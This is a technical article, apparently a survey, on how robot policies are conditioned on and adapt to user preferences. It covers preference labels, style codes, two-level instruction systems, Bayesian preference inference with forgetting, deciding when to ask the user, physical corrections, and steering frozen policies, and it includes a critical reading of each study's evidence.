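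The gain does not come from having more labels. The team collected roughly as many labels for the last overall-preference policy as for their own method (fewer for the shorts, where matching the number was impractical), and that policy's average barely changed. Each label on a single axis took a little over half as long as an overall judgement, because one viewing of the videos yields several labels. Labelling a pair on five axes would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving it one overall label.

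### A combination missing from the demonstrations

The nut task tests whether the policy can combine scores in a way the demonstrations don't show. The demonstrations for the left peg are a mix of fast and slow, but those for the right peg are all slow. The annotators compared rollouts on two axes, speed and peg. When Torne and colleagues asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy succeeded every time and took 253 time steps on average, compared with 348 for plain imitation and more than 390 for the overall-preference policies.

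The policy seems to have learned separately how the speed score changes the movement and how the peg score changes the destination. Keeping the scores separate helped, as a version that averaged the same axis scores and used the average to decide which rollouts to imitate most took 334 steps. Torne and colleagues describe their method as the only one that does well on both pegs, but in their detailed results the overall-preference policies also succeed on the left peg in 96% to 97% of runs, though more slowly.

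This combination was fairly easy because a fast trip to one peg looks much like a fast trip to the other. If the robot carried an empty mug in every fast rollout in a dataset, a policy asked to move fast with a full mug of tea might spill it.

The method also cannot act on a quality outside its chosen axes, so a user who wants less noise has nothing to adjust if the prompt has no noise axis. The reward model accepts any text, so a developer could score the old rollouts for noise and retrain the policy, but those scores may be unreliable if nobody compared rollouts for noise. The experiments were also less freeform than the method's name suggests, because annotators wrote their own axes in only one of the four real tasks. That was the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels. The team fixed the axes in advance for the other three.

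The speed and quality labels in π0.7 work on the same principle. Ai and colleagues set each task's speed target so that only about 15% of the recorded episodes were faster, which is ambitious but still within the data. To test whether labels make poor demonstrations useful, they trained eight models on T-shirts and shorts, with and without labels, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations or all of them. The robot kept improving as worse demonstrations were added with labels, but it could get worse when the labels were left out.

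A label can also have too little influence on the movement. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt, so π0.7 can run with or without the labels. At each step of generating a movement, the software can compute both versions and exaggerate the difference:

guided step = with labels + β · (with labels − without labels)

A larger β makes the labels count for more. The team used values between 1.3 and 2.2.

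### Style codes

Comparing rollouts on several axes takes a lot of human work. *TacStyle* needs only two labels, one for each extreme of a style, such as the gentlest and the firmest wipe. It keeps the style separate from the task and learns the style from demonstrations that are otherwise unlabelled.

During training, an encoder network compresses a whole demonstration into a single number, z. The policy receives z along with the robot's state and has to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A firm wipe and a gentle one call for different actions from the same starting position, so the policy can only predict them well if z carries the style. A second loss spaces the codes:

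spacing loss = (|z₁ − z₂| − β · d)²

Here d is the average distance between two demonstrations' states at matching moments, and β is a scale factor the software also learns (unrelated to the β above). Wipes at three evenly spaced heights should therefore get evenly spaced codes, such as 0, 0.5 and 1.

At run time, a language model replaces the encoder. It receives the user's request, the current code, and the lowest and highest codes with a description of each, and returns a new code. Suppose 0 is the gentlest style and the current code is 0.8. If the user says "slightly more gently than before", the model might return 0.65.

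The paper attributes this to a well-ordered code, which it says lets the language model interpolate "with no additional explanations". However, the prompt includes an explanation that the styles vary linearly and instructions to move by about 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". So an engineer decided how much "slightly" means, and someone with a different idea of it would have to repeat the request.

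*TacStyle* tests its method on two tasks. In simulation, 30 demonstrations showed a robot wiping a table at five heights, pressing harder at the lower ones. In the real test, a robot arm and a person held opposite shoulders of a T-shirt and folded it, with 15 demonstrations covering three levels of tightness. The requests also included styles between the demonstrated ones. *TacStyle* had the lowest average error in both tasks. Policies that took the request directly as text did about as well when every demonstrated style had labels, but much worse when only the extremes did. The spacing loss made little difference in wiping but a substantial difference in folding.

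The methods differed more clearly on relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a fold "a bit more loosely than before", and the folds became steadily looser. Three requests in the other direction made them tighter. The text-based policies settled at one tightness regardless of the direction requested, even when the prompt described the previous fold. Their text encoder gave "more tightly" and "more loosely" similar representations, so the policy had little information to distinguish them.

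There was no user study. GPT-4o mini chose the codes, and a separate instance of it wrote both the labels and the test requests. Two instances of one model probably use "moderately firm" more consistently than two people do. The code covers only one dimension of style, so it cannot express "firmly but slowly". Since the language model must always return a number within the range, a request to wipe more quietly would still change the pressure or leave it as it was. A request for less pressure than in the gentlest demonstration would at best match that demonstration.

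### Task and preference in one prompt

A VLA can take the user's words directly. Li and colleagues join the task and the preference into one line of text, "Task: … Preference: …", which the policy receives at every step with the images from two cameras. For the mug, the preference might be to avoid one area of the table or to turn the handle outward.

To teach a policy what the preference text means, their software generates demonstrations of the same task in the same scene with and without the preference. For a preference to grasp by the handle, it replaces the ordinary grasping routine with one that grasps the handle. For "speed up", it plans a path with fewer intermediate points. Because the scene and task stay the same, only the preference text can account for the difference in movement.

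Instructions can have little effect on a policy even in familiar tasks. If the robots in the training data always put dishes in the dish bin, a policy can predict their actions from the images alone and may not learn to use the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this by instructing π0.7 to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish. It did this far better than the company's earlier models.

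π0.7 also managed to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had only collected data of the opposite. Here the words needed help from pictures. A separate image model, which had learned from web images and video, turned the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look next, and the policy moved towards that picture. The software draws a new picture whenever the instruction for the current step changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

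### Corrections and new goals in mid-task

People at home give longer and vaguer instructions than the short commands attached to most robot demonstrations, and they change their minds. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a system from Physical Intelligence, divides the work between two models. The upper one, a vision-language model, takes camera images and the user's words and writes a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The lower one, a VLA called π0, turns that command into movement.

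The upper model writes a new command every second, and immediately whenever the user speaks. Suppose the robot has picked up a bowl while clearing a table, and the user says "that's not trash". The software transcribes the speech and passes it to the upper model with the current images. The bowl is visible in the gripper, so the upper model can identify it as the object the user means, and it sends the lower model a new prompt to put the bowl back. The system handles a new goal, such as "I also want a KitKat", the same way. The upper model can also reply aloud, and after a temporary instruction such as "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot to carry on.

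Recording thousands of such conversations with a robot would be expensive, so Shi and colleagues generated them with a large vision-language model. They cut remote-controlled demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then gave the model each skill's images and label, such as "pick up the lettuce", and it wrote something a user might have said just before, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" It also wrote corrections, prohibitions and dietary restrictions. They trained the upper model on these synthetic remarks and the real labels.

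The team tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. The system's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than with GPT-4o as the upper model. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot started moving, and once told it to "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o had not been trained on the robot's data and is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current general-purpose model would perform.

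Without the invented conversations, the upper model ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and added pickles to sandwiches when the user had forbidden them. A single VLA given the same conversations, but no upper model, often went back to clearing everything off the table. Both the data and the division into two levels therefore seem to matter. The lower model worked almost flawlessly when a human expert typed the commands, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong command.

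Most of these requests changed which objects the robot should handle, so they are closer to changes of goal than to preferences about movement. A preference such as "gently" has to be included in the short command, and it only has an effect if the lower model has learned to act on that word. The upper model learns what the lower model can do only from the training examples, so it may well send a command that the lower model cannot carry out.

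π0.7 keeps the two levels but gives the lower one more to work with. Besides the labels and pictures, its prompt holds both the overall task and the current step. A person can also take the place of the upper model. Ai and colleagues coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with instructions such as "open the air fryer", although their robot data contained no episodes of that task. Simply asking for the whole task would not have worked, they write. They then trained an upper model on the coaching sessions, and for five such tasks it did roughly as well as the live coach without any new demonstrations of movement. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

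### Choosing what the policy sees

Language can also determine which parts of a scene the policy receives. A *state abstraction* is a simplified version of the scene that keeps only what matters for the task. What matters depends on the user. For example, someone who worries about electronics wants the robot to take account of a laptop on the floor but may not mind if it walks over a shirt.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, build such an abstraction with image-recognition software and GPT-4. The software lists the objects in view and their properties, and GPT-4 selects the relevant items from that list based on the instruction and the preference. In the simulated tests, the software then blanked out everything else in the image, and the policy trained on what was left.

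Users often leave the preference unsaid, so the method infers it from demonstrations. Suppose a user twice shows the robot how to throw away a can, walking straight over a shirt the first time and around a drill the second. The instruction was the same both times, so it can't explain the detour. GPT-4 receives descriptions of both scenes and proposes explanations, each with a probability. If one explanation, such as "avoid electronics", is much more probable than the others, the method adopts it. If the probability is spread over many explanations, the robot asks the user.

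Peng and colleagues tried this example on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After training with the drill and the shirt, the robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations.

The simulated evidence is weaker. In nine scenarios with 20 demonstrations each, the method tended to beat policies that ignored the hidden preference, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. In a 12-person study, participants found stating a preference in words much less effortful and frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list. Policies trained on participants' stated preferences also succeeded more often than policies trained on the language model's best guess.

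The method trains its policy after settling on a preference, so switching to another user's preference is slower than changing a weight or a style code. It also depends heavily on the software that describes the scene. Most failures on Spot happened because that software detected an object but described it badly, so GPT-4 had little basis for deciding whether the object mattered.

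## How does a robot learn a user's preference while it works?

Few people will set preference weights by hand, and many won't mention a preference until the robot violates it. The robot can instead estimate these weights, w, from what its user chooses, demonstrates, says or physically corrects, and pass each new estimate to a fixed policy.

### Updating a probability

*Bayesian inference* gives every candidate preference a probability and revises it after each piece of feedback:

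new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(feedback | w)

The last factor is the chance that a user with preference w would give that feedback. The software multiplies the factors for each possible preference, then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

Suppose the tea-carrying robot considers only two kinds of user, both equally likely at first. A hurried user gives speed a weight of 0.8 and gentleness a weight of 0.2, and a gentle user does the reverse. The robot offers the user two rollouts. A scores 3 for speed and 1 for gentleness, and B scores 1 for speed and 3 for gentleness. For the hurried user, A is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and B is worth 1.4. For the gentle user, these values are reversed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference of 1.2 means each user picks the rollout they value more 77% of the time.

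The user picks B. The gentle candidate gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.77 and the hurried one 0.5 × 0.23, so the probability of a gentle user is now 77%. If the user picks B again, that probability rises to 92%. Each choice of B multiplies the odds of a gentle user by about 3.3, and each choice of A divides them by the same factor.

The robot has to keep moving while it is unsure of the user's preference, so it must choose a w to give the policy. One option is to average the candidates, weighting each by its probability. The weight on speed is then 0.34 after the first answer and 0.25 after the second. This is a sound choice when the score is a weighted sum, because a behaviour's expected score under uncertain weights then equals its score under the average weights.

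Some methods keep only the w that best fits the answers, rather than a probability for each possible w, which can go wrong when there are few answers. If the weight on speed can be anything from 0 to 1, the best-fitting weight after a single choice of B is exactly 0, because B's advantage grows as the weight on speed falls. Averaging all the possible weights by their probability gives about 0.36.

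### When the user changes their mind

The calculation so far assumes that the user's preference never changes. Suppose the user picks B ten times, and the probability of a gentle user passes 99.99%. Then guests arrive, and the user wants the tea quickly and starts picking A every time. It takes ten of these answers just to bring the probability back to 50%.

The robot can respond faster if it gives older answers less weight. In the table, each new answer multiplies the weight of all earlier answers by 0.8 or 0.5.

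| Probability of a gentle user | No forgetting | Factor 0.8 | Factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten choices of B | over 99.99% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Then one choice of A | over 99.99% | 96% | 50% |
| Then a second | 99.99% | 78% | 23% |
| Then a fourth in all | 99.9% | 21% | 11% |
| Then a tenth in all | 50% | 1% | 8% |

With a factor of 0.5, the robot notices the change almost at once, but it can never be more than 92% sure, and one careless answer erases everything it has learned. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of discount when training language models on preference data that has gone out of date.

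The best amount of forgetting depends on how fast preferences change. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, derive a bound on the error of an estimate that uses the last L steps of history:

error ≤ A/√L + 0.71 · (L + 1) · ρ

A measures how noisy the evidence is, and ρ is the rate at which the preference drifts. As the history gets longer, the first term shrinks because noise averages out, while the second grows because the oldest evidence reflects what the user used to want. The best history length L is proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times as fast, the robot should look back a quarter as far. The proof assumes that the history contains enough information to identify a fixed preference.

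### Demonstrations, comparisons and words

Before large language models were common in robotics, most work of this kind relied on comparisons. Dance and Choi (2020) tuned a robot that delivered drinks in a café. Their policy took seven numbers as input. Four limited speed and acceleration, and three set how cautiously the robot behaved around moving people. Five people answered 100 comparisons in total. A neural network predicted how much people would like each setting and estimated its own uncertainty. The software used these estimates to pair current favourites with settings that might be better.

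The participants preferred the final setting in 28 of 30 comparisons with randomly chosen ones. But the same five people had supplied the training answers. The method also pooled those answers, so it found one setting for the café rather than one for each person.

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of feedback using a single frozen policy. A simulated robot searches a house for an object, guided by weights on five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety. Someone in a hurry would put most of the weight on saving time, while a parent whose child has just fallen asleep might put it on safety so that the robot doesn't bump into things.

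For a *demonstration*, a person steers the robot through the house once. The software then looks for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions:

loss(w) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w)

This is the usual imitation loss, except that the policy's parameters stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the five weights.

For *comparisons*, the software uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit the weights w to the user's choices. Hwang and colleagues also tried showing users two groups of rollouts, each group produced under one weighting. A single clumsy rollout matters less in a group, and each choice rules out part of the range of possible weights.

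For *language*, ChatGPT receives the user's instruction and the definitions of the objectives, and returns five weights.

In the table, similarity is the cosine between the estimated weights and the weights human experts chose for the scenario, where 1 is a perfect match. The win rate is how often five participants thought a scenario's rollout suited it better than a rollout for a different scenario, and guessing would give 50%.

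| Feedback | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single rollouts | 0.36 | 55% |
| 500 comparisons of single rollouts | 0.90 | not tested |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |
| One instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 60% |

The similarities look better than they are, because a robot that asked the user nothing and weighted all five objectives equally would score at least 0.45, whatever the right answer was. Learning from fifty single comparisons therefore gave a worse result than using no comparisons. In those runs, the paper's measure of how concentrated the weights are was 0.8. If the measure works like an ordinary Gini index, that is the maximum for five objectives, so the fit had probably put all the weight on one objective, the same jump to an extreme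 as in the tea example.

Comparing groups performed best here, but its win rate was only 15 percentage points above guessing. Participants ranked the language method second despite its low similarity, so the experts' weights may be a poor guide to what people like to watch. With only five participants, these rankings are all uncertain.

Hwang and colleagues assumed that preferences are constant and linear, and left preferences that change over time to future work. Some later research dropped the fixed list of objectives. Peng and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 explain a user's detour in words. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tests whether a model can infer a preference from a record of the user's earlier behaviour, a new instruction and the current surroundings. The record has no labels and may reflect several preferences, so the model must infer which one is relevant now.

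### Choosing when to ask

Every question interrupts the user, so a robot should ask only when the answer is likely to improve what it does next. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a calculation the robot can repeat at every step to decide whether to ask.

1. Find the best action under the current probabilities, and its expected value.

2. For each answer the user might give, work out the new probabilities and the value of the best action under them.

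3. Average those values by how likely each answer is, and subtract the value from step 1. The difference is the *expected value of information*.

4. If the most valuable question is worth more than a threshold c, ask it. A higher c means fewer interruptions.

In the tea example, when both kinds of user are equally likely, each rollout has an expected value of 2.0. After one answer, the robot can pick a rollout with an expected value of 2.32, so the question is worth 0.32. Asking again is worth nothing, because neither answer would make rollout A the better choice. Another B would raise the probability of a gentle user to 92%, and an A would return it to 50%. Under this method, the robot therefore doesn't ask questions merely to become more certain.

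Two more questions together could change the robot's choice, but the calculation evaluates each question as if no others will follow, a weakness that Myers and colleagues acknowledge. Their printed formula also appears to contain a mistake. It takes the best action separately for each possible preference before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The steps above follow their description in words, which makes sense.

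A study tested the method with 22 people and a simulated car on a busy motorway. The questions were about the car's next action, such as whether to slow down behind another car or change lanes to overtake it. One rival method asked questions at random, and the other asked whenever the value of the best action was very uncertain.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
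| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at important points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The uncertainty method mostly repeated its questions. It measured uncertainty but not whether an answer would help. Participants rated the new method higher than random questions on every statement, but compared with the uncertainty method, only the difference on the statement about important points was statistically significant.

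The motorway simulation could pause while the user chose between two clear options, but a real car can't, and few people can say which of two sets of joint velocities they prefer. Myers and colleagues suggest showing users simulated previews of the two actions. They also used a real robot arm to push a cup to a marked spot, but a program answered the questions instead of a person.

For continuous movement, the robot averages the actions that suit each candidate preference, so it can fail the same way as a policy that averages conflicting demonstrations.

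### One push on the arm

Users sometimes correct a robot without being asked, by taking hold of it and pushing it. *Learning from Physical Human Feedback* (2022) describes Object Preference Adaptation, a method that learns from a single push. It assumes the user pushed the robot because they want it to approach an object, avoid it or face it in a particular way.

The policy first learns to imitate randomly generated movements around imaginary objects, some of which attract the robot while others repel it. Some objects also set the angle at which the robot should hold what it carries. The network's main weights represent how objects in general influence a movement, and a few separate numbers for each object represent what that particular object does. A new object starts with numbers that make the policy ignore it.

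When someone pushes the arm, the software replaces the actual path with a straight line from the start of the push to its end, on the assumption that people care where the arm ends up and not how it got there. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers assigned to the objects until the policy would have made the straight-line movement by itself. Little data is enough because the main weights stay frozen.

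In a test on a real robot, an arm carried cans from one place to another, and an inspector pushed it to make it show them each can at a certain angle. After one push and about a second of computing, the robot did this in the original scene and in five new ones. One method that learns a new reward function needed ten pushes and at least 30 seconds to do as well in the original scene, and it did poorly in the new ones. Another such method did poorly in both the original and new scenes, even with two minutes of training.

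The inspector sometimes attracted the robot so strongly that it never delivered the can. The method therefore uses a separate planner that forces the movement to end at the goal. It also requires the exact position and angle of every object, and it cannot represent a preference that isn't about an object, such as "slower". More recent work on corrections, such as *Who Taught the Robot That?*, changes the policy's parameters instead.

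### Remarks that depend on the room

A user who says "slow down" in a crowded kitchen may not want the robot to move slowly along an empty corridor. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) store such remarks as rules that apply only in certain surroundings. A preference-conditioned policy based on de Heuvel and colleagues' work drives the robot, and three models determine the policy's weights.

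A vision-language model identifies the type of room, the lighting, the objects in view, their rough distances and whether anyone is present from the camera image. A language model turns each of the user's remarks into a written rule that includes when it applies, and adds it to a list the user can read and edit. If a new remark contradicts an old rule, the new rule replaces it. A second language model then uses the scene description and the relevant rules to set four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

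This system stores preferences as written rules, without probabilities, so one remark is enough to overturn a rule that has stood for months. Users who change their minds don't have to answer a series of further questions before the robot adapts. But a misunderstood remark changes the rules just as completely. Such mistakes are easier to find in written rules than in a list of probabilities.

In the study, 24 participants described how a robot should move through several pictured rooms, then rated the rules and explanations that two language models produced from their descriptions. The study did not test the robot's driving. The better model's rules scored 6.35 out of 7 for being easy to interpret. In a separate test on 27 scenes, the most accurate model's weights differed by about 0.1 on average from weights the researchers had set by hand.

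The team also ran a real robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, five times in each condition. After a request to stay well away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 metres in the supermarket. In the kitchen, a request for the most efficient route shortened the path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres. But the robot also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so by these averages the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14.

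The models are also slow. On average, they took 9.6 seconds to describe the scene, 5.9 to update the rules and 3.3 to set the weights. In the meantime, the policy keeps driving and avoiding collisions, but with the old weights. If someone walks into view and a stored rule applies to them, the new weights arrive about 13 seconds later. At its normal office speed, the robot covers 3 metres in that time, which is more than the entire 2.8-metre office route. Faster models would help, and those in the tests were already old in 2026.

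Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the vision model detects a person who isn't there or misses one who is. They also suggest that when a remark conflicts with the existing rules, the robot should ask the user instead of letting a language model decide.

### Learning the candidates from data

The methods so far require someone to decide in advance what users might care about. *Variational preference learning* (2024) instead learns this from many people's comparisons. The data records which comparisons came from the same person, but not what that person wanted.

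An encoder network reads several of one user's choices and produces a code z, a short list of numbers with a margin of uncertainty around it. A reward model then scores rollouts for a user with that code. The two networks train together on this loss:

loss = −Σ log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β · D

The first part is small when the code z helps predict the user's choices. D measures how far the distribution of the code departs from a standard normal distribution. Keeping D small stops the encoder from giving every user an arbitrary code, so users who make similar choices get similar codes. A policy that takes z as input can then adapt to a new user after a few answers, without retraining. However, a user who is unlike anyone in the data still gets a code, and that code describes a different kind of user.

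A policy can also take the user's earlier choices directly as input instead of an explicit code, which is called *in-context adaptation*. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on histories of choices from three groups of simulated users. With a new user, it offers two answers to a question, adds the user's choice to its input and moves on to the next question, all without changing its parameters.

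Over 15 such turns, its answers earned steadily higher rewards, including for users whose tastes were a mixture of the three groups. It also did better than a method that blends three separately trained networks. But the test was a *bandit* problem, in which a choice has no effect on what happens next, whereas a robot's choices do. The test also had four possible answers and used questions from the training set. The result is therefore only a first indication that the idea might work on a robot.

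If a user's preferences change during a task, the code or estimate that represents them must change too. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynamic Preference Inference, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over its objectives' weights and updates it from recent experience. The method trains the part that infers the weights together with the policy that uses them. In simulated queues, mazes and continuous control tasks where events changed which objectives mattered, it recovered better after the change than policies with fixed weights.

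The new weights are inferred from the returns the agent has been getting, not from a user's answers. This suits changes that affect the agent's own experience, such as a queue that suddenly grows. If someone decides they would rather have their tea fast but doesn't say so, the returns for speed and gentleness stay the same and provide no evidence of the new preference.

Bui and Huynh consider a robot that does receive a statement of the user's preference, but one that may be late or inaccurate. A network estimates the true weights from recent history, and the robot mixes the two:

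w = (1 − α) · stated w + α · inferred w

The policy averages the user's stated weights with the weights it infers, giving the inferred ones a share α that is smaller when they are more uncertain. For example, if the stated weight on speed is 0.8, the inferred weight is 0.4 and α is 0.25, the policy uses 0.7. On a simulated humanoid with drifting preferences, this method earned an average weighted reward of 4.45 per step, compared with 3.37 for the best of three earlier methods. On a building's energy controls, the gain was tiny (7.08 against 7.03).

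The software drew these changing preferences at random, so no person was involved. In the paper's formal setup, the rewards for each objective also don't depend on what the user wants. This suggests that the useful evidence in the history is the earlier statements, and that the network mainly learns to smooth out their errors.

### When the assumptions are wrong

A robot can only infer a preference that is among its candidates. Suppose the tea drinker weights speed and gentleness equally. Rollouts A and B are then worth the same to them, so they choose at random, and the robot's probability for each candidate drifts up and down as the answers come in. After 25 answers, there is a 69% chance that the robot assigns at least 97% probability to one of its two candidates, even though both are wrong.

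The robot could catch this error by checking its predictions against the user's choices. A gentle user should pick B in about 19 of 25 questions, but this user would pick it in 12 or 13. A poor match means the list of candidates is missing something, though the robot still wouldn't know what.

A longer list of features can make a preference harder to learn. In the experiment with the cans, the researchers also tested an older method that learns weights for a fixed list of features. It was the most accurate method tested when given only the two features that mattered. But when the list was more realistic, with five irrelevant objects and 180 possible angles, it learned to come close to the inspector but held the cans at the wrong angle. Dance and Choi describe the same dilemma for preference models in general, since simple models may fit people badly and complex ones need many more answers.

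The second assumption is that people choose as consistently as the model predicts. Myers and colleagues told their participants to express consistent preferences, which people at home won't always do. Suppose a gentle user is distracted and picks B only 60% of the time, instead of the predicted 77%. After six choices of B and four of A, the robot would calculate a 92% probability that the user is gentle. If its model used the correct 60% rate, it would calculate only 69%.

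Some answers look erratic only because the model is missing a fact. A user might want gentle carrying in the evening, when a child is asleep, and fast carrying in the morning. If the model doesn't take the time of day into account, these preferences will look inconsistent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing facts *hidden context*, and uses the term for irrational choices and differences between people too. It argues that preference learning almost always involves some hidden context, which violates the standard choice model. Forgetting doesn't help much in this example, because the robot would have to learn the same preference again every evening, whereas a rule that includes the time of day would let it keep both preferences.

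Finally, all these methods assume that feedback expresses a preference. Suppose a camera fault makes the robot pass too close to someone, who pushes it away. That person may not want more distance than most people do. *Learning from Physical Human Feedback* acknowledges that a push can either correct bad behaviour or express a preference, but its method treats both the same way. The robot would therefore keep its distance from then on, and the camera fault would remain.

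When a user pushes a robot away, the robot could consider its own mistake as a possible explanation. Suppose a gentle user pushes the robot away on 40% of normal close passes and a hurried user on 5%. If the robot assumes that it never makes mistakes, one push raises the probability that the user is gentle from 50% to 89%. If it assumes that one pass in ten is a mistake, and that either kind of user pushes it away after 95% of mistakes, the probability rises only to 76%. This method requires a realistic estimate of how often the robot makes mistakes, and an unnoticed fault would make that estimate too low.

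## What if the robot's policy cannot yet do what the user prefers?

A preference input can only select behaviour that the policy learned in training. If the mug is carried 10 to 12 cm above the table in every demonstration, the network will still produce an action when the user asks for 20 cm, but nothing in training determined what that action should be.

Running the policy many times rarely helps. *PrefPI* uses the term *effective support* for the rollouts that a policy has a realistic chance of producing. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot arm made a small detour on its way to an object. Over 250 rollouts, the detour averaged 1.90 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. If these detours follow a normal distribution, the largest of 250 should be about 1.96 cm and the largest of a million about 2.01 cm, so a user who wants a 5 cm detour will practically never see one.

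Engineers can *steer* the policy, which means changing the robot's movements at run time while the policy's parameters stay frozen, or they can update the parameters from the user's feedback. Steering is quicker and easier to undo. Updating can change the robot's behavior more, but it may damage skills the robot already had.

### Steering a frozen policy

The simplest way to steer a policy is to have it propose several movements and carry out the one that suits the user best. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares this with editing the proposals. In its simulations, a delivery robot drives to front doors, and its policy proposes 16 paths at a time. The user wants the robot to keep off lawns. The robot can't reliably climb steps of 10 cm or more, so avoiding steps takes priority over avoiding grass.

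The software gives each path a cost g for steps and a cost f for grass. The gradient ∇f is the change to the path that would increase f fastest, so the software moves the path the opposite way:

change to the path = −η(∇f + λ∇g)

Here η sets the size of the change. λ is zero when avoiding the grass also does enough to avoid steps. Otherwise, the software makes λ just large enough to stop g from rising, and to lower g where possible. A weighted sum uses a fixed number in place of λ, so a long stretch of grass can outweigh a step that the robot can't climb. After editing the paths, the software keeps those with the lowest step cost, then selects the ones with the least grass from among them.

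The table shows averages over three runs of the same 60 trips.

| | Trips completed | Metres on grass per trip | Trips without grass | Metres driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| Choosing among its paths | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Editing by weighted sum | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Editing by priority, then choosing | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 36.9 |

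Choosing among the policy's proposals helped a little, but few of the proposed paths went all the way around a lawn. Editing created such paths, which were about a third longer. *VLS* (2026) notes that choosing is also inefficient when the user wants something precise, because most proposals will miss it.

This kind of steering looks only a short way ahead. On three of the 180 trips, the robot moved onto ground that was free of grass and steps, then couldn't climb back onto the pavement it needed to reach the door.

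The benefit was smaller when Jia and How steered a robot arm carrying objects past things it should avoid. Choosing among proposals barely changed how far the object travelled inside the forbidden zone (0.401 metres, against 0.408 for the policy alone). Editing reduced this to 0.355 metres, and a well-tuned weighted sum did just as well. The team also had to correct for the arm moving much less than its commands implied. In a typical case, the commands added up to 315 mm but the arm moved 98 mm, so without the correction, the edits would have been based on a path the arm didn't follow.

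Editing by gradient requires a formula for what the user wants. An engineer can write one for a preference about grass, or for a personal limit such as a minimum distance from someone's face. When no formula is available, a learned model can score the movements, but *VG-Steer* (2026) points out that such models stop giving reliable guidance in situations unlike their training data. A behaviour that is new to the policy may well be new to the scoring model too.

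*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) keeps the policy closer to familiar movements. It steers policies that turn random numbers into a movement in a single step. The method searches for numbers whose movement satisfies a constraint, such as keeping an object upright, and favours those the policy could plausibly have drawn anyway. It did better than taking the best of several random proposals. Because the policy still generates every movement, the search can find rare behaviours but cannot add new ones.

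### Rearranging what the robot has learned

Some preferences only require the robot to rearrange steps it already knows. ReStruct, a method Pan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, edits the structure of a task and then changes the robot's movements to match.

The method needs a policy with two layers. The upper layer is a *state machine*, which represents the task as phases, such as reaching and grasping, and the transitions between them. Each transition stores actions that the demonstrations contain at that point. The lower layer is a neural controller that blends the stored actions according to what the camera shows, adds a correction, and keeps the result within the range of the stored actions.

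Suppose the demonstrations show a robot picking up a red cube and a blue cube in either order, and the user wants the red one first.

1. Check the chart. A vision-language model looks at images from each group of similar situations. If one group covers picking up either cube, the model splits it by colour.

2. Write the rule. The model turns the preference into a formula in *temporal logic*, a notation for the order of events. Here it would say "at some point pick up the red cube, and later the blue one". Standard software converts the formula into a second chart, which accepts only sequences that obey it.

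3. Combine the two charts. The result allows a sequence only if both charts do.

4. Replay the demonstrations. The software runs a stored sample of them through the combined chart and discards any that break the rule. It refills the arrows with actions from the remaining ones and deletes the arrows that none of them uses.

5. Run the frozen controller with the new stored actions.

The fourth step makes the plan physically workable. Gripping a can from above works for dropping it in a bin, but when the robot places the can on a shelf, its hand may not fit under the board above. If the software changed only the chart, the robot would head for the shelf with the wrong grip. When Pan and colleagues left out the replay, the share of runs that completed the task in the preferred way fell from 98% to 14% for stacking cubes, from 95% to 64% for inserting a peg, and from 50% to 16% for pushing a T-shaped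 block to two positions in order.

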